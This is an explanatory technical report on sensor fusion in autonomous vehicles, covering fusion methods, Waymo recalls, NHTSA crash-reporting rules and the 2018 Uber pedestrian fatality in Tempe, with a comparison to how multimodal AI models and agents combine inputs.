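# Sensor fusion failures in autonomous vehicles and what they imply for multimodal AI agents

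## How vehicles and AI models combine several inputs

Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is around a vehicle. Cars that steer and brake by themselves depend on it because no single sensor works in all conditions. A camera loses detail in the dark, and a radar gives only a rough outline of what it detects. Engineers call each kind of input a modality, whether it is camera images, laser distance readings, text or sound. Large AI models now also take in several modalities, and some act on the result by operating a computer or a robot. In both vehicles and AI models, the combined result can be wrong even when one of the inputs was right. How this happens depends on how the system combines its inputs, which vehicles and AI models do in quite different ways.

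### What each sensor measures

A camera is a passive sensor, which records light from the scene. Radar and lidar are active, meaning they send out energy and measure what comes back.

Camera images carry the most information about what a thing is. They show the colour of a traffic light, the words on a sign, and the difference between a cyclist and a post, but they don't record distance. In the simplest camera model, a point at sideways position X and distance Z lands on the image at x = fX/Z, where f is the focal length. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so a car 1.8 metres wide at 20 metres looks as wide as a 3.6-metre-wide object at 40 metres. Software has to estimate distance from an assumption, such as a flat road or a known lane width, or from patterns a neural network has learned. These assumptions can be fragile. Reddy and Liu (2026) note in *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle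 Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* that for methods that assume a flat road, a camera pitch of only 2° produces errors above 10%. Glare and sudden changes of light also degrade the image, and the driverless taxi company Waymo (2026) lists raindrops, road grime and ice as problems for cameras on conventional cars.

Lidar measures distance directly, in most designs by timing laser pulses. The distance is d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light and t is the round-trip time, so an echo after 400 nanoseconds means an object is about 60 metres away. Many echoes together form a point cloud, a three-dimensional outline of the surroundings that is accurate to centimetres. Fog, rain and snow scatter the beam, which removes points from the cloud and adds false ones. Lidar also has difficulty with glass and very dark surfaces because it needs a surface that reflects the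 beam. Highly reflective signs can distort the points near them.

Car radar uses radio waves, typically at 77 to 79 gigahertz. It measures distance, angle and, through the Doppler shift of the echo, the speed at which an object approaches or recedes. Darkness and bad weather have little effect on it. Its resolution is low, however, and its echoes depend heavily on material. According to *3D Human Pose and Shape Estimation from LiDAR Point Clouds* (2025), metal can amplify the signal, while wood and glass may remain nearly invisible. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) also describes interference from other radars, as well as multipath reflections, in which a signal bounces off a second surface and produces a "ghost" object where there is nothing. Radar also has trouble separating a stopped car from the stationary things around it.

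Cameras, lidar and radar cannot reliably detect objects hidden behind other objects. A parked van between the car and a pedestrian blocks both light and laser pulses, and sensors on the same roof mostly share that blocked view.

Many automated vehicles also carry a detailed map, which they use as another input alongside their sensors. Automotive Dive describes how Waymo's software matches custom maps with live sensor data to work out exactly where the car is. A map can show fixed features that the sensors can't see, such as those around a corner or behind a van. However, it records the road as it was on the day of the survey, so it still shows a lane as open if a construction crew closed it yesterday.

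The number of these inputs in a vehicle depends largely on cost. Reddy and Liu estimate that an automotive lidar costs $500 to $5,000, a radar $100 to $300 and a camera $20 to $50. Waymo (2024) fits its sixth-generation system with 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones to detect sirens. An ordinary family car may have a few cameras and one radar, or no radar.

### From detections to a driving plan

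Before software can combine sensor readings, it has to put them all in one coordinate system and on one clock, and small errors in either matter. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, gives the example of a radar reading taken at 1.000 seconds that reaches the computer at 1.030 seconds. If the software uses the arrival time, the position of an object closing at 30 metres per second is off by 0.9 metres, even though the radar is working correctly.

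The first main step is detection. An algorithm, now usually a neural network, picks out objects in one camera frame or lidar sweep and gives each a position and often a provisional class with a confidence score. A detection covers only a single instant, so to determine where an object is going, the system needs a track, which is a running record of the object's identity, past positions, speed and class.

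The second step is to match new detections to existing tracks. The software predicts each track's current position, most simply by assuming constant velocity, and compares it with the new detections. A "gate" excludes matches that are too unlikely, measuring the difference between prediction and detection in units of the expected error. If the expected error is 0.5 metres in distance and 1° in angle, and the two errors are unrelated, a detection that is off by 1 metre and 1° scores (1/0.5)² + (1/1)² = 5. For two measurements, a common cut-off is 9.21, which keeps 99% of true matches if the error model is right. A detection that is off by 2 metres and 1° scores 17, so the gate rejects it, even if it came from the same car.

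An assignment algorithm then pairs the remaining candidates to minimize the total mismatch. This works well on an open road, but it can swap the identities of two pedestrians who cross paths. More elaborate trackers therefore spread the update over several plausible pairings, or keep competing histories for a few frames until later evidence distinguishes between them.

Some detections and tracks go unmatched. An unmatched detection may start a new track, but many systems confirm the track only after a set number of hits in the last few frames, so that stray echoes aren't treated as objects. When a track has no matching detection, the software "coasts" it, moving it forward at its last known velocity with growing uncertainty, and deletes it after a time limit. Both settings are compromises, because strict confirmation delays the response to a real obstacle and quick deletion drops the track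 of a pedestrian who has merely walked behind a van.

Classification decides whether the object is a car, a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else, and path prediction depends on the result. Gammelli and colleagues suggest starting with a constant-velocity model for vehicles, a model that includes turn rate for objects that turn, and a constant-acceleration model for pedestrians or stop-and-go traffic. The planner uses the predicted paths to choose the car's own trajectory, and a control module turns that trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. The cycle repeats many times a second. Some newer systems replace parts of this chain with one network that goes from sensor data to a driving action, which makes the steps less distinct, though they are still needed.

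### Raw data, features or finished detections

Fusion can happen at different points along this chain.

Early fusion combines raw data, typically by projecting radar or lidar points onto the camera image so that a pixel has both a colour and a distance. The network receives all the sensor data, but a slight misalignment gives a pedestrian the distance of the background behind them.

Mid-level fusion runs each sensor's data through a separate network, which turns it into learned features (lists of numbers that describe edges, shapes or motion), and then merges the features, often on a grid that shows the scene from above. Mid-level fusion is less sensitive to exact calibration than early fusion, and *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that most recent camera-radar models use it. However, the merged features are hard to read, and an engineer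 can't easily tell which sensor a feature came from.

In late fusion, each sensor's pipeline produces its own list of detections, and the system then combines the lists. *Detecting Multi-Sensor Fusion Errors in Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (Zhong, Hu and colleagues, 2022) describes this method as widely used in open-source commercial-grade systems because it is simple. Its example is Openpilot, a driver assistance package in which the camera and radar each output the relative speed of the vehicle ahead and its longitudinal and lateral distance. Only the camera's output includes a confidence value. Late fusion is easy to inspect and to extend with another sensor, but it needs a rule for handling disagreements between the lists, and it discards information early. *RICCARDO* (2025), which uses radar to correct the distances of objects found by a camera, acknowledges that radar points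 are of little help once the camera stage has missed an object.

In practice, researchers don't always agree on which label fits a method. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) notes that some classify PointPainting, which attaches image classifications to lidar points, as early fusion, while others place it between early and mid-level fusion.

### Weighing two estimates

Suppose two sensors measure the same distance. They give z₁ and z₂, with error variances σ₁² and σ₂² (the variance is the square of the standard deviation, the typical spread of the readings). If the errors are independent and centred on zero, the best weighted average is

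z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂, with w₁ = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²) and w₂ = 1 − w₁,

and its own variance is

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²).

Each sensor's weight is proportional to 1/variance, so the sensor with less variance counts for more. The combined variance is always smaller than either sensor's variance.

*Extraction and Assessment of Naturalistic Human Driving Trajectories* (2020) tracked cars with a roadside camera and radar at 35 to 135 metres. Along the road, the standard deviation was 0.50 metres for the camera and 0.29 metres for the radar. If the radar measures 60.0 metres to a car and the camera measures 61.0 metres, the inverse variances are 1/0.29² ≈ 11.9 and 1/0.50² = 4.0, so the radar gets a weight of 0.75 and the camera 0.25. The combined distance is 60.25 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.25 metres. A plain average would give 60.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.29 metres,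 no better than the radar alone.

The camera was more precise than the radar for sideways position. Its spread was 0.10 metres and the radar's was 0.24 metres, so the formula gives the camera 85% of the weight. The usual argument for pairing the two sensors is that each is more precise where the other is less so.

The real combined tracks had a spread of 0.29 metres along the road, not the 0.25 metres given by the formula. Part of the difference may come from the reference positions, which were themselves uncertain by about 0.22 metres. The camera also had a constant offset of −0.56 metres, which has to be found and subtracted before the formula is applied. The second equation, which gives the spread, does not take into account how far apart the readings are. If the camera had given 80 metres, the combined estimate would be about 65 metres, where neither sensor had placed a car, and the stated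 spread would still be 0.25 metres. Gates are used partly to prevent such averages. The formula also assumes that the sensors' errors are independent, and errors with a shared cause make the stated spread too small.

Trackers apply the same arithmetic over time. *State Estimation* (2026) shows that the update step of the Kalman filter, the standard tool, is a weighted average of the position predicted from the track and the new measurement. A track with a long, steady history therefore changes only slowly in response to a surprising measurement, unless the filter allows for sudden changes.

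### How a multimodal model combines its inputs

A multimodal model is a large neural network that takes in several kinds of input and produces text or actions. It has no list of objects and no table of sensor variances. *OmniScope* (2026) describes the typical layout as a video encoder, an audio encoder, a projector and a language model, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni as the example.

The encoders turn everything into tokens, the units that a language model processes. In text, a token is usually a word or part of a word, and the model represents each token as a long list of numbers. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and computes a token for each patch or group of patches. For sound, the model *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) computes a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy each pitch carries at each moment, and condenses it into tokens at a fixed rate. In *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026),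 the rate is 25 tokens per second. The projector maps image and sound tokens into the same numerical space as the text tokens. For video, the model receives picture and sound from the same stretch of time side by side.

From there on, the language model handles all tokens alike, and they mix through an operation called attention. For every token i the network computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each a list of numbers. The weight that token i gives to token j is

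aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d),

where d is the length of the lists and the sum runs over all tokens available to i. The new content of token i is the average of the values vⱼ with these weights. If only two tokens are available and their scores (the terms in the exponent) are 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

Attention also computes a weighted average with weights that add up to one. But a sensor engineer gets the weights from measured error, while attention gets them from how well a query matches a key. Training adjusts the matrices that produce queries and keys so that the outputs fit the training data better, and nobody sets a weight for "image" or "text" by hand. A model may well learn to rely less on a blurred picture if its training rewarded that, but the formula doesn't require it. Because the operation repeats over many layers, each with several sets of weights in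 parallel, no single number measures how much the image counted in an answer.

### What an agent adds

A multimodal agent is a multimodal model that acts over many steps, for example on a computer or through a robot. On a computer, it receives an instruction and an observation of the screen, produces a click or keystroke, and then receives a new observation.

The observation can be a screenshot or an accessibility tree, a text description of buttons, fields and menus that operating systems maintain for screen readers. On web pages, the page's code serves a similar purpose. In *SCUBA* (2025), a test on business software, the agent gets a numbered list in which one line stands for a search box and another for a button with three notifications. A third form of observation overlays such numbers on the screenshot. *ComponentBench* (2026) sets agents the same tasks with different combinations of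 these inputs because the choice of input changes what an agent can do.

*OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark across six platforms, uses only screenshots in its main experiments. Screenshots are available everywhere, whereas accessibility data can be incomplete or missing, depending on the application. But an agent given only screenshots has no second description of the same screen to check them against.

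Much of an agent's input comes from outside the screen. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) lists memory traces, retrieved documents, execution logs, tool outputs, files and permission status. Tool outputs are the results of searches, programs and database queries the agent runs. Memory may be the earlier part of the session or notes the agent has saved. Sessions can be long, since people needed about 68 steps on average for the tasks in OS-Omni. A note from step 5 and a query result from step 60 both enter the model as text tokens, and unless the developer adds a date or source label, little shows which is older or less reliable. A vehicle's tracker, by contrast, increases the uncertainty of a track that has had no new detection.

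### Who is driving

Driver assistance systems and automated driving systems can use the same camera and radar, but they differ legally and in practice. A driver assistance system steers and brakes while a human driver must supervise and remains responsible. An automated driving system does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as road type, weather and speed, which are called its operational design domain.

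SAE International, an engineering body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) reserves the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5. A Level 2 feature can keep the car in its lane and control its distance from the car ahead at the same time, but the person behind the wheel is still driving, even with feet off the pedals. At Level 3, that person may stop watching the road but must take over on request. A driverless taxi that operates within a local area is Level 4 and never requires a person to take over. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* stresses that the levels describe features, not whole vehicles, so one car can switch from Level 3 to Level 2 when it leaves the motorway. The levels are technical categories, and local law determines who pays or faces charges after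 a collision.

Level 2 cars and driverless taxis differ in who is supposed to catch a sensor fusion error. If a Level 2 car's software combines its inputs incorrectly, the design relies on the driver to be watching the road and brake. This makes a weaker set of sensors defensible in theory, but the outcome then depends on whether the driver is actually watching. A driverless taxi has no driver to step in, so its own software has to detect that the combined picture is wrong.

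## What counts as a sensor fusion failure

An automated vehicle can get the road wrong, or do the wrong thing on a road it has got right, for reasons that have nothing to do with sensor fusion. In the strict sense, a sensor fusion failure is an event for which the answer to all three of these questions is yes:

1. Did at least one channel (a sensor or the map) carry the information the vehicle needed, in time to act on it?
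2. Did the software lose that information, or let something else outweigh it, when it combined the channels?
3. Would a correct combination have changed what the vehicle did?

Trackers also combine new readings with old ones, so dropping what a camera recorded two seconds earlier counts as a loss.

"Correct" should mean the best estimate that the software could have made at the time, given how often each kind of reading is wrong. Judging by hindsight is less fair, because after a crash an investigator can nearly always find some reading that pointed to the obstacle. If the same sensor had produced a hundred similar readings that day with nothing there, it may have been reasonable to discount the next one.

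The last question is about the vehicle's action, which is easier to establish than the outcome. A car at 40 mph that takes half a second to respond and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared would stop in about 32 metres. If its lidar detects an obstacle at 20 metres, the car would hit the obstacle even if the software used the reading, but at about 29 mph instead of 40. Discarding the reading is still a fusion failure because the car would otherwise have braked.

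### Similar failures with other causes

A broken sensor alone doesn't count as a fusion failure. If mud covers the only camera that faces a traffic light, no channel has the light's colour, so no method of combining the channels can recover it. But if a second camera has a clear view and the software keeps relying on the muddy one, the fusion has failed. A blind spot that all the sensors share, such as the space behind a parked van, isn't a fusion failure either. Even perfect fusion can't reveal a pedestrian there, and the remedy is a lower speed or a sensor in another place.

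Prediction errors come later in the processing chain. In December 2023, a Waymo in Phoenix hit a pickup that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A few minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same pickup. Waymo wrote in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, that its software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Nothing in Waymo's description suggests that the cars failed to detect the pickup.

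A vehicle can also perceive a scene correctly and still make a bad decision. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus and then moved off while its red lights were still flashing. The cars had evidently detected the bus. Waymo also mentions features that keep its cars from impeding priority vehicles, which suggests that a rule about when to proceed was at fault, but a car that had lost track of the flashing lights might behave the same way. Waymo updated the software, but according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), most of the violations came after the update, and NHTSA is now investigating whether it failed.

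### Flood water, closed lanes and a utility pole

Three other Waymo recalls are harder to classify.

On 20 April 2026, an unoccupied Waymo came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected "potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which covered 3,791 vehicles. At least one channel carried the needed information, and a car that gave that information enough weight would have stopped. But the information doesn't seem to have been lost, since the car slowed for the water. On Waymo's account, the car detected the hazard adequately but made a bad decision about how to respond.

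The word "potentially" leaves some doubt. If one sensor gave strong evidence of deep water and the fusion step reduced it to a weak suspicion, slowing down could have been a sensible response to a bad estimate. Waymo doesn't say which sensors detected the water or how certain the system was. The interim remedy doesn't help settle this, because it only keeps cars off faster roads when and where the flood risk is high. NHTSA replied that Waymo had supplied no final remedy and told the company to file an amended report.

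The construction-zone recall covered 3,871 vehicles and two groups of events. In Phoenix, Waymos drove past ramp closure signs into planned freeway construction zones once on 11 April 2026 and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven Waymos in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a lane closure and entered lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the May events to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone.

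That "and/or" joins two different kinds of failure. If the car recognized the construction zone and entered it to avoid something else, it made a bad decision. If it didn't recognize the zone, perhaps no channel identified the closure. Or perhaps the cameras did, but the system gave more weight to a map that showed the lane as open, which would be a fusion failure. A car that drives between cones has probably detected each cone as an object to avoid without recognizing that together they closed the lane. Waymo doesn't say what the cameras, the lidar or the map contributed.

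Waymo's remedy addressed both explanations. The company improved its cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority over other hazards, and made the cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. It also changed its operations to better identify planned closures, which suggests that the Phoenix cars may have lacked advance information about the closures, although the signs were in front of them.

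The utility-pole recall of 2024 is the strongest candidate of the three. On 21 May of that year, an empty Waymo pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden utility pole. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, Waymo lists four conditions that all had to hold for such a collision:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the driveable surface.
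- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, but it presumably estimates how much harm a collision with the object would do. The pole had a score, so the system must have detected it. But the score was too low to make the car steer around the pole, and the map had no edge to keep the car away. Waymo corrected both the score and the map. Since all four conditions were necessary for the crash, either correction alone would have prevented it.

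The pole recall therefore meets the definition if scoring an object counts as part of combining the inputs. But the system may have combined the inputs correctly, with a single wrong score causing the failure afterwards. A fusion failure is plausible but unproven without the readings behind the score.

### The freeway pause of November 2026

Waymo returned to freeways on 25 June 2026, and by 29 June all its driverless cars had the new software. Its cars then entered closed freeway lanes in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and in three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November. A department spokesperson told KQED that the latest incidents had come after restrictions and corrective actions that followed the events of 18 May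 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). On 17 November, Waymo said it had temporarily restricted freeway driving in its other markets as well (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

Two days later Waymo filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. The closed-lane recall had no final remedy by the end of November. According to Claims Journal, Waymo's public explanation is that a car may enter and continue along a closed lane in unusual circumstances, which is too little detail to classify the failure. But the new incidents show that the June changes to recognition and priorities weren't enough.

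One of the incidents behind the California ban looks less like a fusion failure. Highway patrol officers were holding back traffic with a rolling road block, in which patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes. A Waymo tried to get past, briefly using the shoulder. It had presumably detected the patrol cars, since it was trying to go around them. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, argues that the car did not understand a social convention, and notes that the manoeuvre confuses some human drivers the first time they meet it. If no channel represented what the weaving meant, combining the channels could not have lost that information.

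The other November recall concerns intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision involving a Waymo that had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the problem as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. If the software dropped the signal when the officer was hidden, that would be a fusion failure even if every sensor worked, because the software lost correct information while combining past and present readings. But it is unclear from the published accounts what the officer last signaled or whether the car was still tracking the officer. Waymo completed an update for this problem on 6 November.

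### Why near misses matter

Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents of that autumn caused no collisions or injuries. Whether a car in a closed lane hits someone depends partly on whether a worker is standing there. The same software error can lead to a near miss or a crash, so a near miss can be as informative about the software as a crash.

Near misses are also more common. The construction-zone filing and the autumn counts add up to at least 24 entries into closed freeway areas between April and November 2026. These entries aren't independent evidence, because cars in a fleet run largely the same software. Seven cars that make the same mistake on one day may have revealed only one fault. For the same reason, one near miss is a warning about every car with that software. The second collision with the towed pickup came minutes after the first.

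Outsiders often learn little about a near miss. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge". A car might behave like that if its inputs gave conflicting lane positions, or if its planner kept switching between two routes even though the car perceived the road accurately. Only someone with the car's logs could tell which had happened.

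### What US crash reports leave out

The main public source on automated vehicle crashes in the United States is the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. The current order, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report a crash on a public road if the vehicle's automated system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash and the crash had certain consequences.

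| Consequence | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an air bag deployment, or a vehicle hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report for this reason alone |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
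| Smaller damage in some circumstances, such as a crash with no other vehicle | Monthly report | No report |
| No physical impact | No report | No report |

The last row excludes near misses, unless the vehicle contributed to someone else's collision. NHTSA can still investigate incidents without a crash, but the order doesn't require companies to report them.

NHTSA calls these crash reports a primary source of information about potential defects. They can prompt an investigation, but they can't show how often sensor fusion fails because they provide neither a count of fusion failures nor a measure of exposure, such as miles driven. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that companies don't have to submit their mileage or fleet size. The published files describe the vehicle, the road, what the vehicle hit and the course of events, but NHTSA's summary of their contents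 doesn't mention any record of what each sensor detected.

The number of reports also depends on how much each company knows. A driverless taxi operator usually has detailed data soon after a crash. Private individuals own most Level 2 cars, and some of those cars record or transmit little, so the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. NHTSA warns that companies with better data may therefore report more crashes. After its first report, a company must pass on any new information it receives, but it does not have to investigate further.

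Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative, where an explanation would normally appear. According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla redacted all three in its reports on two crashes in October 2025. It had verified that driver assistance was engaged in both cars (Popa, 2026). On 6 October, a truck hit a Model 3 that had stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway and pushed it into a second truck. On 31 October, a pickup struck another Model 3 that had stopped on a freeway in Arizona. Both Tesla drivers died. The news site Electrek matched the crashes to Tesla's reports in August 2026.

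These cars may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which could be a fusion failure. They may also have stopped because the driver wasn't responding, or because the driver pressed the brake. The public version of the reports fits all three explanations.

The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but it is blank or marked "NR", for "not reported", in Waymo's filings on the flood, the construction zones, the utility pole and the towed pickup. Outsiders learn about the causes from the descriptions of the defect and the remedy instead.

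The most detailed public accounts of what sensors detected come mainly from investigations of deaths and serious injuries, such as those after the 2018 Uber crash and the 2023 Cruise crash. Relying on these accounts can make fusion failures seem more or less common than they are. Suppose a fleet has 100 fusion failures and 100 bad decisions in a year, and that 10% of the fusion failures but only 2% of the bad decisions lead to a severe crash. Investigators who look only at severe crashes will find ten fusion failures and two bad decisions. They would attribute 83% of the cases to fusion, although it caused only half of the errors. If the percentages were reversed, fusion would seem to be a minor problem. There are no public data on whether severe crashes overstate or understate fusion's actual share of errors.

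## Evidence detected and then discarded: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Two of the best-documented crashes between automated cars and pedestrians involved discarded evidence, which is correct information about the pedestrian that a sensor delivered and the software then dropped or stopped using. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Its software disregarded her earlier positions whenever it reclassified her. In 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Its software lost her true position just before the impact and used an incorrect one to choose its next manoeuvre.

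### Uber's timeline in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, about 115 metres from the nearest crosswalk. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was approaching in the right-hand lane at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The car had one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and an Uber operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. It hit the woman at 39 mph, and she died at the scene.

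The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published two detailed accounts of the Uber crash. *Vehicle Automation Report* explains the software, and *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) covers the full investigation. Investigators built a timeline from a playback of the sensor data that Uber supplied. They also compared the car's recorded motion with data from Volvo's modules and found the two consistent. Uber's system reported no sensor failures on the trip.

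| Seconds before impact | Sensor and class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar: vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Lidar: other (unknown object) | Static |
| 4.2 | Lidar: vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Lidar: vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar: switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Lidar: bicycle | Static |
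| 2.5 | Lidar: bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Lidar: other | Static; partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Lidar: bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. The timeline attributes every classification to radar or lidar, and the NTSB doesn't state how the software interpreted the camera images. She becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact.

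Judging by the lane widths, the woman walked 9 or 10 metres in those 5.6 seconds, an average of roughly 1.7 metres per second. Yet the system repeatedly predicted that she would stay where she was. Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, the positions already recorded for it. Each class except "other" had a typical goal, so the software normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It treated objects classed as "other" as static and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path.

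When the software changed its classification of the woman, it stopped using her past positions and restarted its prediction from her current one.

The NTSB doesn't give Uber's reason for this rule. A plausible one is that trackers sometimes attach a detection to the wrong track, and a sudden change of class can be a sign of that. Clearing the history then keeps the tracker from treating a parked car's past positions as a cyclist's. But the class can also change because the classifier is unsure about a single object, such as a person walking beside a bicycle.

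### Why one observation gives no velocity

Velocity is the change in position divided by the time it took:

v = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁).

A single lidar observation gives the software only one position, x₁, at one time, t₁. A person standing at that spot and a person walking through it produce the same reading, so any "static" label assigned before a second position is available is a default. Radar can measure speed in one reading, but only the part directed towards or away from the sensor.

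Even with a second position, the velocity estimate is poor at first, because a short interval magnifies any position error. If two positions are measured Δt apart, each with an independent error of standard deviation σ, the velocity has an error of √2·σ/Δt. If σ is 0.1 metres for the centre of a person with a bicycle, two observations 0.1 seconds apart give a velocity error of 1.4 metres per second, nearly the woman's walking speed. With observations a full second apart, the error falls to 0.14 metres per second. Each reset therefore discarded a good velocity estimate and left the software with a poor one or none.

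At 2.6 seconds before impact, lidar had been detecting her for just as long, and she had moved more than 4 metres sideways in that time. On the same assumption, her first and last positions alone would have been enough to calculate her velocity to within about 0.05 metres per second. At that speed, she would enter the car's lane in a little over a second. But the software had just changed her class to "bicycle", so it predicted that she would stay still.

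The system may also have lost information when tracking passed from radar to lidar. Radar had detected her first and estimated her speed, but when lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the system treated her as a new object whose velocity it couldn't determine. The NTSB says the system favoured certain sensors and more recent detections, but it doesn't publish the ranking, so it is unclear exactly why the radar estimate didn't carry over.

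This second loss probably mattered less. The woman was walking almost at right angles to the car's direction of travel, so the Doppler shift would have shown little about her sideways movement. Radar's measurements of her position were probably too rough to help either. She was nearly 110 metres away, where an angular error of 1° shifts the measured position sideways by 1.9 metres, and she walked only about 0.7 metres in the 0.4 seconds before lidar detected her. The lidar positions that the software later dropped were much better evidence of where she was going.

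### One second without braking

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the system detected an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it to the right. By 1.2 seconds, it had again classified the object as a bicycle and predicted that it would be fully in the car's path, and the car could no longer steer around it.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second but received no alert when it began. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

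After that second, the car would brake if it could still avoid the collision within Uber's limits. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually. Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard to reduce the force of an unavoidable crash. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked only after the car had hit the woman.

If the car had braked fully when the one-second suppression began, the impact speed would have been about 15 mph. The car was then about 22 metres from the point of impact and travelling at 43 mph. The estimate allows 0.2 seconds for the brakes to respond and uses the average deceleration of 0.92 g that Tempe police calculated the car could achieve on that road.

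The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to rank competing commands. When Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, its system avoided the collision in 17, mostly by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results may be optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, and because the car was travelling at about 44 mph, while Volvo's system could avoid or soften such collisions only up to 43 mph.

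The car didn't brake at the end because of action suppression and the disabled Volvo system, neither of which was a fusion failure. Action suppression was a rule about how to act on a hazard the system had already recognized, and disabling the Volvo system removed a separate safeguard.

### Would keeping the history have been enough?

After the crash, Uber changed the software to use all of an object's previous positions even when the object's classification changed. It also removed action suppression, raised the jerk limit (how quickly braking could increase) to 20 metres per second cubed, and kept Volvo's emergency braking active. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

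Uber then ran the recorded sensor data through a version of the software from September 2018. The NTSB reports that Uber found this version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It would have predicted her path across the road and started controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact.

The simulation is good evidence that the sensors had delivered enough information in time. It is weaker evidence about the role of the tracking history, because the new version contained other changes and classified the pedestrian correctly. Uber didn't report a simulation that changed only how the software handled that history.

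The crash meets all three parts of the test for a fusion failure. Lidar recorded the pedestrian's positions from 5.2 seconds before impact, the software stopped using those positions when it changed her class, and combining the data correctly would have changed what the car did. Within Uber's original limits, braking took 1.4 seconds to reach full strength. The car would have travelled about 26 metres in that time and another 16 before stopping, or 42 in total. At 2.5 seconds before impact, it was still about 46 metres away. If the software had predicted her path correctly even then, the car could have stopped without emergency braking, provided the brakes responded almost at once.

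The main rival explanation is that the software lacked the right class. The NTSB states that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the design didn't account for such people. This was clearly part of the cause, because the software would have kept her history if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian. It could also sometimes use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict that they would cross away from a crosswalk.

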